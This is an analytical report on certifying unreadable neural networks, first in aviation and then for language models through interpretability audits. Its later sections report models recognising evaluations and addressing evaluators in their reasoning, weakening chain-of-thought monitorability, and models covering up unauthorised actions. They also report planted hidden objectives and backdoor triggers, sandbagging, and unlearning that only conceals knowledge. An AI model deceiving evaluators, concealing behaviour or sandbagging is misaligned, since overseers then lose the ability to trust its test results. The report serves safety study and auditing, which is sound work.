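On the strict view, even imperfect inspection is valuable as a separate check from testing, because a reader can notice a fault that appears only on inputs nobody thought to test. Readable code also helps after a failure. Within weeks, investigators traced the Ariane failure to a single conversion, and engineers can correct a fault like that and work out which other parts of the program depend on the faulty code. When a network fails, developers usually retrain it. Retraining can change every weight, so they have to consider whether the new version has faults that the old one didn't.

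The reply still weakens the argument. If certifiers accept that inspection misses some faults, they need to know how much safety it adds, and they have no good way to measure this. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote in 2001 that nobody had managed to define objective test measures of software quality, and that this was one reason for relying on structural coverage. If a network had failed less often than hand-written software over a long period of comparable use, it would be hard to justify rejecting it only because nobody could read it. Developers can collect that evidence for functions where failures are tolerable and frequent enough to count. They can't collect it for level A functions before the aircraft flies, so the demand for a readable system is hardest to dismiss there.

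## The case for certifying a network without reading it

Opponents of the strict view think certifiers could replace inspection with evidence from controls over the data and training, statistical tests, mathematical proofs, and system designs that stop a wrong output from doing harm.

If certifiers refuse a network, they may also have no readable program to approve in its place. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve.

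### Controlling the data and the training

EASA uses the term learning assurance for evidence that developers chose the data and trained the network properly. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean stretched this into a W to make room for training:

1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the network has to work.
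2. They collect and label data that represents this domain, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
3. They choose a design, a training method and measures of performance, then train the network.
4. They test the trained network on the test data.
5. They convert it into the form that will run on the aircraft, for example by rounding the weights to save memory.
6. They test the converted network, because the conversion may have changed its behaviour.
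7. Independent reviewers check the data and the training, and the team checks the finished network against the original requirements.

In the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA also asks developers to list the ways the network can fail and to choose performance measures that give a cautious estimate of how likely each failure is. A single accuracy figure would not do this. A runway detector that misses the runway and one that reports it in the wrong place could have the same accuracy, but the second error may be far more dangerous.

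In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) show what controlling the data can involve when they upgrade their sign reader from level D to level C. They wrote 20 requirements for the images, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged each image with the requirements it met, much as Aravantinos and Diehl had proposed, and a tool turned the tags into two-way links between images and requirements. A reviewer could then notice, for example, that there were no foggy images.

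However, four images could give every requirement at least one example. The requirements allow 1,296 combinations of conditions, and a dataset could meet all 20 without including, for example, an image of a snowy dusk at San Diego. The team also looked at how the images were distributed across the requirements, which helps, but a reviewer would still have to decide which combinations matter.

A more basic worry is that developers could follow every step of learning assurance and still produce a network with a dangerous fault. Defenders can reply that DO-178C also consists largely of demands on the development process, and that the benefit of those demands hasn't been measured either. But reviewers working under DO-178C also examine the resulting code, while under learning assurance they examine almost everything except the weights.

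EASA doesn't yet accept this evidence for the most critical functions. According to the concept paper, the agency will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain nothing at level A or B. EASA attributes this limit to a lack of operating experience and of accepted methods for meeting some of its harder objectives, and says it will revisit it as experience grows.

### The rules in late 2026

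Aviation regulators are still writing the rules that would make such evidence sufficient. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not answered them. It had also not published a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

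In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present.

In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) defines transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. None of this seems to require anyone to read a network's weights. A developer might satisfy much of it with good documentation and a clear cockpit display, even if nobody could say what any neuron does.

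When Dmitriev and colleagues compared DO-178C with the guidance EASA had published by 2023, they similarly found no EASA objective for tracing low-level requirements or for structural coverage, which are the checks that trained networks fail.

The main technical standard for machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing it together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked use cases, is due in mid-2027.

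The same committee had earlier published a statement of concerns. Dmitriev and colleagues cite it on how machine learning conflicts with existing standards over explainability, traceability and coverage. Developers can't rely on any particular solution to these conflicts until the committee publishes the final standard.

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800) as a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. Its published scope doesn't mention explainability or cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example of building such an argument for an object detector.

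The US Federal Aviation Administration has sponsored research on a more flexible approach. Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the "Overarching Properties" to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. A developer argues that the system has three properties, instead of meeting dozens of detailed objectives. The stated behaviour must be what people want, the system must behave as stated, and anything in the system beyond what the stated behaviour requires must do no unacceptable harm. The last property has the same purpose as structural coverage. A developer can show it in other ways, but still needs some evidence about what else the network has learned to do.

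### Testing until the failure rate is low enough

A certifier who can't inspect a system can still measure how often it fails. Suppose a network fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

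Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule works for hours of operation as well as for separate trials. The table applies it to the usual limits for large aircraft, which become stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | One aircraft flying nonstop | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
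|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | About 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

Testing could therefore support a claim about a level C function, where the worst effect of a failure is major, but not about a level A one. An airline could collect the hours by running the network on ordinary flights without letting it control anything. Somebody would still have to work out the correct answer for each situation to recognise a failure, and this kind of test can't show what would happen if the network's actions changed the situations it faced next.

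A single failure raises the hours needed for the 10⁻⁵ limit from 300,000 to about 474,000. If the developers respond by retraining the network, the count should start again because the new version has different weights.

The trials also have to be independent. The runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* has a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, so by the rule of three, testers would need 30,000 approaches without a failure. Taking 100 images from each of 300 landings would not be enough, because images from one landing have the same runway, weather and light. In the worst case, the detector would succeed on all of them or fail on all of them. The test would then amount to 300 trials, enough to show only that the failure rate is below 1%. As a related precaution, the detector's developers never split the images of one landing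 between the training set and the certification set.

#### When use differs from the test

The rule of three assumes that each situation is as common in the test as in use. Suppose a runway detector fails on one in ten snowy approaches and never otherwise. If one approach in 100,000 is snowy in the test, the failure rate is one in a million, and the detector has a 97% chance of getting through 30,000 approaches without a failure. At an airport where one approach in ten is snowy, the same detector fails on 1% of approaches, which is 100 times the limit.

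Defining the operational design domain doesn't solve this by itself. In a simplified illustration, the developers of the runway detector allow approach angles from 1 to 7 degrees and assume the angles cluster tightly around 3. London City Airport's 5.5-degree approach is within that range, but a random sample of 30,000 approaches from the assumed distribution would almost certainly include none that steep.

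Supporters of statistical certification can respond by testing each important condition separately. This works for a handful of conditions, but the number of tests soon becomes very large. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 for each of the 1,296 combinations in the sign classifier's image requirements would take about 39 million independent tests.

EASA also expects developers to detect inputs from outside the intended conditions and to keep assessing safety with data from service after approval. If snowy approaches turn out to be more common in service than in the test, the operator can restrict the system or extend the test. This is reasonable for failures that can be tolerated a few times, but for a catastrophic failure, the first evidence that the test was unrepresentative might be an accident.

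Even EASA is cautious about this kind of evidence. It says that linking probability in machine learning to conventional safety analysis is challenging and needs further work. It also warns that bounds on how well a network generalises usually apply to its average error, so developers should look separately for conditions where errors are concentrated.

### Proving what a network can't do

Formal verification can cover situations that no test includes. Developers state a range of inputs and a limit on the output, and a solver tries to prove that no input in the range breaks the limit.

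A small network might decide whether to sound the landing-gear warning from the altitude, gear position, airspeed and rate of descent. The developers could use the solver to try to prove that the warning sounds at every altitude below 500 feet with the gear up, whatever the airspeed and rate of descent. Structural coverage can't reveal whether the network has learned to suppress the warning at some rare combination of airspeed and rate of descent. If it had, the proof would fail, and a complete solver with enough time would find an example.

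The simplest way to construct such a proof is to work out the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, and two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x + 1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The output *y* must never exceed 1 when *x* is between 0 and 2. Over that range, 2*x* − 1 runs from −1 to 3, so the first neuron's output is between 0 and 3. The second neuron's output is between 1 and 3. The highest output these ranges allow is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, which is too high to prove the requirement.

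The requirement is actually true, since the real maximum is 0. The calculation missed this because it combined the first neuron's highest value with the second neuron's lowest, although no single input produces both. Splitting the range in half reduces the error:

| Range of *x* | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 3 | −3 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | −2 to 0 |
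| 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | −2 to 1 |

The output is at most 0 in the lower half and at most 1 in the upper half, which proves the requirement for every number between 0 and 2. Testing individual numbers could not prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

#### From collision avoidance to larger networks

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks, including one about the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far away and much slower.

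Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLU neurons, but each neuron can be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid checking most of them by showing that particular neurons stay on or off throughout the input range. This gets harder as networks grow, and *Bounding the Black Box* put the practical limit in 2026 at a few thousand neurons.

Verifiers can sometimes handle much larger networks if the range of inputs is tiny, because few neurons switch on or off within that range. The annual competition for verification tools has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the tools only had to rule out errors caused by very small changes to particular images.

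To verify a network, a solver needs a mathematical statement of the requirement, and tasks like recognising pedestrians don't have one. This is a more serious limitation than network size. Developers can prove that a network's answer for one photograph stays the same if every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. But a raindrop on the lens may change the image far more than that, and the next photograph needs a new proof.

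Supporters can accept this and use formal verification only where the inputs are a few meaningful quantities, such as distance, speed and heading. For these networks, a proof may be better evidence than inspection, since a correct proof covers every case, including any that a reviewer reading code might overlook. The developers still have to think of the right properties to prove. ACAS Xu's developers had the original table as a guide to correct behaviour, but most networks have no such guide.

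The proof must also apply to the network as it runs on the aircraft. Many solvers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. Developers therefore have to allow a margin for rounding or verify the arithmetic that the hardware performs.

### Two networks checking each other

A developer may not need to show that a network is reliable if the rest of the system can catch its mistakes. Aviation engineers already build systems from parts with a lower assurance level than the whole, as long as independent parts check one another. Dmitriev and colleagues used this principle for the level C version of their sign classifier, which can brake the aircraft automatically.

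Two networks look for signs in the same camera images. The team made them as different as it could:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Main image-processing network | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

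Different people built the two networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware. Each network outputs the type of sign and a box showing where it is. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the results. If the types match and the boxes overlap enough, the monitor forwards the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

The monitor measures overlap as

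$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. On the test images, the average was 0.66. The team set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time.

This is a loose standard. Two boxes of the same size can be offset by half their width and still score 0.33. More importantly, the team chose the threshold for availability, so it doesn't show how many dangerous errors would get through. To estimate that, they would need to know how often both networks make the same mistake, which the paper doesn't report.

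#### What the second network replaces

The case for level C rests on an analysis of 23 objectives that go beyond level D. Dmitriev and colleagues report meeting 14 directly, covering four by testing the network models instead of the final code on the aircraft's hardware, and justifying the other five by the architecture.

Four of those five are identifying derived low-level requirements (those that don't follow directly from a higher-level one), tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, and achieving test coverage of the low-level requirements and of the code's structure. Nobody can meet these four in the usual way for a trained network. The team's detailed analysis suggests that conventional methods could meet the fifth, which concerns how software components exchange data and control. The team argues that a fault these checks would have found in one network is unlikely to occur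 in the other at the same time. It doesn't claim to have traced or covered anything inside the networks.

How well this works therefore depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose each network misreads 1% of signs. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on one sign in 10,000. Now suppose 2% of signs are hard to read, perhaps because of glare, and each network misreads half of those and none of the others. Each still has an error rate of 1%, but both are now wrong on one sign in 200, 50 times as often. The monitor will catch the cases where they give different wrong answers, but not those where they give the same one, and it may have nothing to compare if both overlook a sign completely.

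Using different designs and data should reduce shared errors, but how much is an empirical question. EASA asks developers who duplicate a function to take particular care that the parts' errors are uncorrelated. To show directly that both networks give the same wrong answer on fewer than one sign in 10,000, the team would need to test them on about 30,000 independent signs without such a failure. Adding the second network makes the team more likely to meet that target, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed, because showing the same rate for a single network would take as many signs.

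The tests would also have to use real images. The networks in this study learned from two flight simulators, and the team measured the networks' agreement on images from one of those simulators. A dirty lens or a faded sign could mislead both networks in ways that neither simulator would reveal.

EASA's guidance is another obstacle because it doesn't let developers lower the assurance level of items within a machine-learning "constituent", though they can assign different levels to separate constituents of the same system. The sign classifier's route to level C might therefore depend on whether EASA regarded its two networks as one constituent or two. Dmitriev and colleagues present the system as a way to reach level C, but EASA hasn't certified it.

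### Monitors that don't need a second network

A monitor can also check the aircraft's behaviour instead of the network's output. In this design, called run-time assurance, a simpler backup takes over from the network if the aircraft gets too close to a safety limit. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, combines monitoring of this general kind with a network that uses a camera to steer an unmanned aircraft down the middle of a runway.

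Suppose the monitor gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and applies the brakes if it is more than 5 metres off centre. On a runway 45 metres wide, an aircraft drifting sideways at 2 metres per second would take almost nine seconds to get from there to the edge. If the aircraft can always stop within that time, it will stay on the runway however badly the network steers. The certifier would have to check the position sensor, the monitor and the brakes, but would not need to read the network's weights.

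The idea works here because it is much easier to tell whether an aircraft is off centre than to steer it by camera. But the only way to check that a sign says "do not enter" may be to read it again, which is why Dmitriev and colleagues needed a second network. Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs have the same problem. EASA notes that it may be fairly simple to check whether a few sensor readings are within their expected ranges, but much harder for images. A detector for unusual images may itself be a trained network, in which case the certifier needs evidence about that network too.

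A backup also has to be available and safe to use. Braking is a good response on a runway at low speed, but not right after take-off. If the backup is a pilot, the pilot has to notice the handover and have enough time to act. If a monitor intervenes too often, crews may start to ignore it or switch it off.

If the monitor is simple and the backup is safe, even someone who holds the strict view could approve the system, because the software that keeps the aircraft on the runway would be ordinary code that reviewers could read in full.

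## What reading a language model's internals adds to an audit

A runway monitor works because engineers can say exactly when an aircraft has drifted too far. Nobody can define unsafe behaviour that precisely for a general-purpose language model, because the same model may summarise a contract, write code and answer a question about drug doses. An assessor therefore has no full specification to test the model against, and there is usually no simple backup that could take over.

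Some researchers treat whatever they can read of a network as partial evidence, which may be useful even if most of the network stays obscure. This position falls between refusing models that nobody can read and approving them without looking inside. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now work in roughly this way. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the change in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of networks and now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

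### Models that suspect a test

Testing a language model is harder if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model does not misbehave in any of 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, a tester could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model always behaves well on prompts it classifies as likely tests, and it classifies 96% of the test prompts that way, only 40 of the results are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. With 40 clean results, the true rate could be as high as 7% at the same confidence level.

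This assumption is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then act exactly as it would have anyway. But its outputs alone don't show whether the thought changed its behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had this problem in October 2026 with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models, but it also mentioned being tested much more often, so Apollo was less confident that the improvement was real.

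Assessors have often relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Argon sometimes treated this text as something others would read. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. Lindsey cites test results showing that Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey also cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

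An assessor who can read and change a model's activations can also suppress those linked to suspicion and run the test again. Anthropic described such an experiment in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document that reports its tests of the model. The researchers found internal representations related to fake or suspicious situations, and some of these representations had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

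That result suggests the model's ordinary scores were slightly inflated. It is weaker evidence about how the model would behave in real use, because suppressing part of a network can also damage it in ways unrelated to suspicion. A good control is to suppress unrelated representations by the same amount and see whether behaviour worsens as much.

Internal evidence can also help after an incident. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted. If the chain of thought is incomplete, they may have to look for the answer in the activations.

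### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows what is hidden in a real model, so it is hard to measure whether looking inside helps. Researchers therefore hide something in a model themselves and ask other people to find it.

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude an objective its users wouldn't want, which was to please reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of these graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of the biases and to avoid admitting this when asked. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which suggests it had learned a general objective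 rather than just a list of habits.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

The successful teams could both inspect the model's internals and search its training documents, where the biases were written out in plain English. Some of them used sparse autoencoders to find features connected with the biases. With only one team in the other condition, the exercise shows that deeper access helped, but not how much of the help came from reading the network.

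### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Shone and Dunlap separated these effects better in the second part of their work on neurons. They compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, which are trained further to change their behaviour, with the same neuron in the original model. Fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons that already had a role, so a description of the original neuron can help explain what the new training did.

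According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the test used 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model that don't require retraining all of it. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. Some of the 58 had learned false facts, some exploited flaws in how their answers were scored, and some assumed that the user was a particular gender. Others played a version of the board game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word but denying correct guesses.

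Claude Opus 5.5 audited the models without knowing what training each had received. It examined every model three times with each of three sets of tools, which gave 174 audits per set on the models with hidden behaviors.

| What the auditor could use | Correct | Approximate number of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% | 70 |
| Outputs, plus steering the model further in the direction that fine-tuning had moved it | 61% | 106 |
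| Outputs and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% | 130 |

Each set of tools includes the one before, so the last row shows that the neurons added 14 percentage points, on top of the 21 that steering had already added. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, but it doesn't require knowing what any neuron does.

An audit that looks only at outputs can miss behaviour that its prompts don't trigger. In one case, a model had been trained to bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but with neuron readings the auditor identified it all three times. Structural coverage in aviation similarly exposes lines of code that no test has run, although coverage tools flag every such line and neuron readings reveal only some of the hidden behaviours.

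There are reasons to expect worse results in practice. The auditor could compare each model with the original, which wouldn't help if the original already had the fault. The researchers knew the right answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 also did the marking, using descriptions of how each model had been trained. The percentages exclude the clean models, so they don't measure false accusations. Even if the auditor accused none of the 10 clean models tested, it could still wrongly accuse about a quarter of clean models in general.

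Shone and Dunlap also tried using neurons to detect harmful text. They or an AI agent chose the neurons by examining the passages that made them fire, their automated descriptions and the words they promoted. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Like sparse autoencoders, neurons are therefore mainly useful for hazards that nobody has collected examples of yet.

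### Knowledge that a model only seems to have lost

A developer may claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to break into computer systems. Developers usually check these removal methods, called unlearning, by giving the model an exam. Shone and Dunlap found that a model can fail the exam and still have the knowledge.

The study tested 23 models that had gone through unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some scored only about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve.

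The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of each answer. A model that gives the correct text a probability of 3% and each wrong one 1% still ranks the correct answer first, even if it picks letters at random. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first most of the time on questions they could answer before unlearning.

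Taken alone, this could overstate how much the models retained. Some correct answers sound more plausible than the wrong ones, and the original model is especially likely to have got those questions right. Results from another model that was never trained on cybersecurity would show how often plausibility alone leads to the correct answer.

The evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. 凤凰网 describes two ways the unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupts the network's calculations. Methods of this type produced the exam scores that looked most successful. With the other group, which includes gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the correct answer seems to emerge partway through the network, but the last layers suppress it. Neurons that are active on all text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, or hundreds of times as strongly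 with TAR.

If the knowledge is only hidden, undoing the change should bring it back, and in several cases it did:

- In a few models, the researchers reset a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier activations, and some suppressed answers returned to first place.
- With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions pushed the model's internal signal in one particular direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions with the correct answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

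Deeb and Roger reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without examining any neurons. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then tested them on other facts that couldn't be worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning. Their experiment shows that the knowledge was recoverable, and the work on neurons helps explain how the unlearning methods had hidden it.

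How much this matters depends on who has access to the model's weights. If the weights are secure and users can only send the model questions, a reliable block on dangerous answers may be enough. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can try to remove the block. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the developer is promising only that dangerous answers are blocked, or that the model lacks the information to produce them.

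### Who gets to look

Outsiders can examine the internals of the leading commercial models only if the developer lets them. Until recently, most outside assessors had much less access than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, for example, describes letting independent groups evaluate early versions of the company's models, starting with GPT-4. Evaluators can learn a lot from such a version, but they usually can't see individual activations.

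Auditors' access to models has widened during 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to examine the information and publish reasoned conclusions instead. The update also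 names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire specialise in reading networks' internals. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each assessor will work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

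Redactions can leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

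An audit of neurons could also run into this difficulty, because a list of the neurons behind a dangerous ability might tell an attacker which ones to change. If the list were withheld, readers would have to trust the assessor, so its independence and skill would matter more. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

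### What the law requires

All of this access is voluntary. None of the main frontier AI laws in Europe or the United States appears to require anyone to examine a model's internals, although the European rules come closest.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It doesn't explicitly require these methods to include reading the network's internals. If interpretability became a normal part of evaluation, regulators could argue that "state of the art" covers it. The European Commission can also conduct its own evaluations and request access to a model, including its source code. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice supporting the Act agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, which may include activations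 and gradients where appropriate.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. When one of these needs approval from an outside body, that body can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. Under DO-178C, by contrast, reviewers read the code from the start.

American states have focused on what companies disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit.

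Illinois has gone further with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These are audits of companies, and an auditor could probably do much of the work by comparing a company's records with its published commitments. A developer might then have to show that it checked a model's internals before release if it had promised to, but would have less to prove otherwise.

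Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI must not become harder for people to scrutinise as it becomes more capable. Under current laws, a company could release a model that was harder to scrutinise than its predecessor, provided it met its other obligations.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

The auditing exercises are better evidence that internals can reveal a fault than that they can clear a model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and the auditor never accuses a clean one. At the detection rates that Shone and Dunlap measured, the results would be:

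| Evidence | Hidden behaviours found | Missed | Share of the models passed that have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Outputs, steering and neurons | 75 | 25 | 2.7% |

Before the audit, one model in ten had a hidden behaviour. Among models that pass the fuller audit, about one in 37 still has one. A company choosing between models might reasonably pay for this improvement, but it falls far short of the confidence that certifiers want for critical functions.

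Even the 2.7% figure assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. AISI made the search harder in an exercise it published in December 2025, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. Another team tried ten detection methods but couldn't reliably identify the underperforming models. Methods that relied on outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internals were more promising, but other behaviours the first team had trained in could make these methods give wrong results.

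Repeating an audit with the same tools may not help much, because whatever concealed a behaviour the first time will often conceal it again. Shone and Dunlap's unlearning results have a similar limit. They are good evidence that 14 of the 23 models kept their knowledge, but the other nine may have lost theirs or may still have it in a form the test didn't detect.

Once an auditor suspects a particular fault, checking for it can be easy. For the model with the 2027 trigger, the auditor can put that year in a prompt and see whether Israeli food comes up. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor has no such prompt to try.

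## Whether a fully described network could be certified by inspection

When an audit finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the model is clean or the search was too narrow. A complete account of the model's parts might seem to solve this, because any hidden behaviour would have to show up in it. Suppose the optimists are right, and every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has an accurate short description. A certifier could then read the whole network, much as a reviewer reads code.

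### How long the reading would take

Reviewing one description for each of the 458,752 neurons, at five minutes each, would take one person about 38,000 hours, or 19 working years. A team of 20 could do it in a year, which is a lot of work but not unreasonable. The same team would need 14 years for the largest Llama 3 model.

In five minutes, a reviewer can only check whether a description fits a few examples. Checking 30,000 passages for false alarms, at one second each, would take the reviewer more than eight hours per neuron, or about 1,900 working years for the 8B model. Neurons also act together, and spending one second on each of the roughly 105 billion pairs would take nearly 15,000 working years. Most pairs probably don't matter, but the reviewer would need other evidence to know which ones to skip.

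Machines therefore have to write and test the descriptions, which they can do cheaply. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such descriptions, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations in *The Residual Stream* (2026), but a certifier still lacks a reason to believe the descriptions.

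### Qualifying the tool that writes the descriptions

Under DO-178C, developers who let a tool do a reviewer's work must either verify the tool's output or qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. Verifying the output would again require years of reading, so developers would have to qualify the model that writes the descriptions.

The companion standard DO-330 sets out how to do this. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the assurance level of the aircraft software.

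| Role of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
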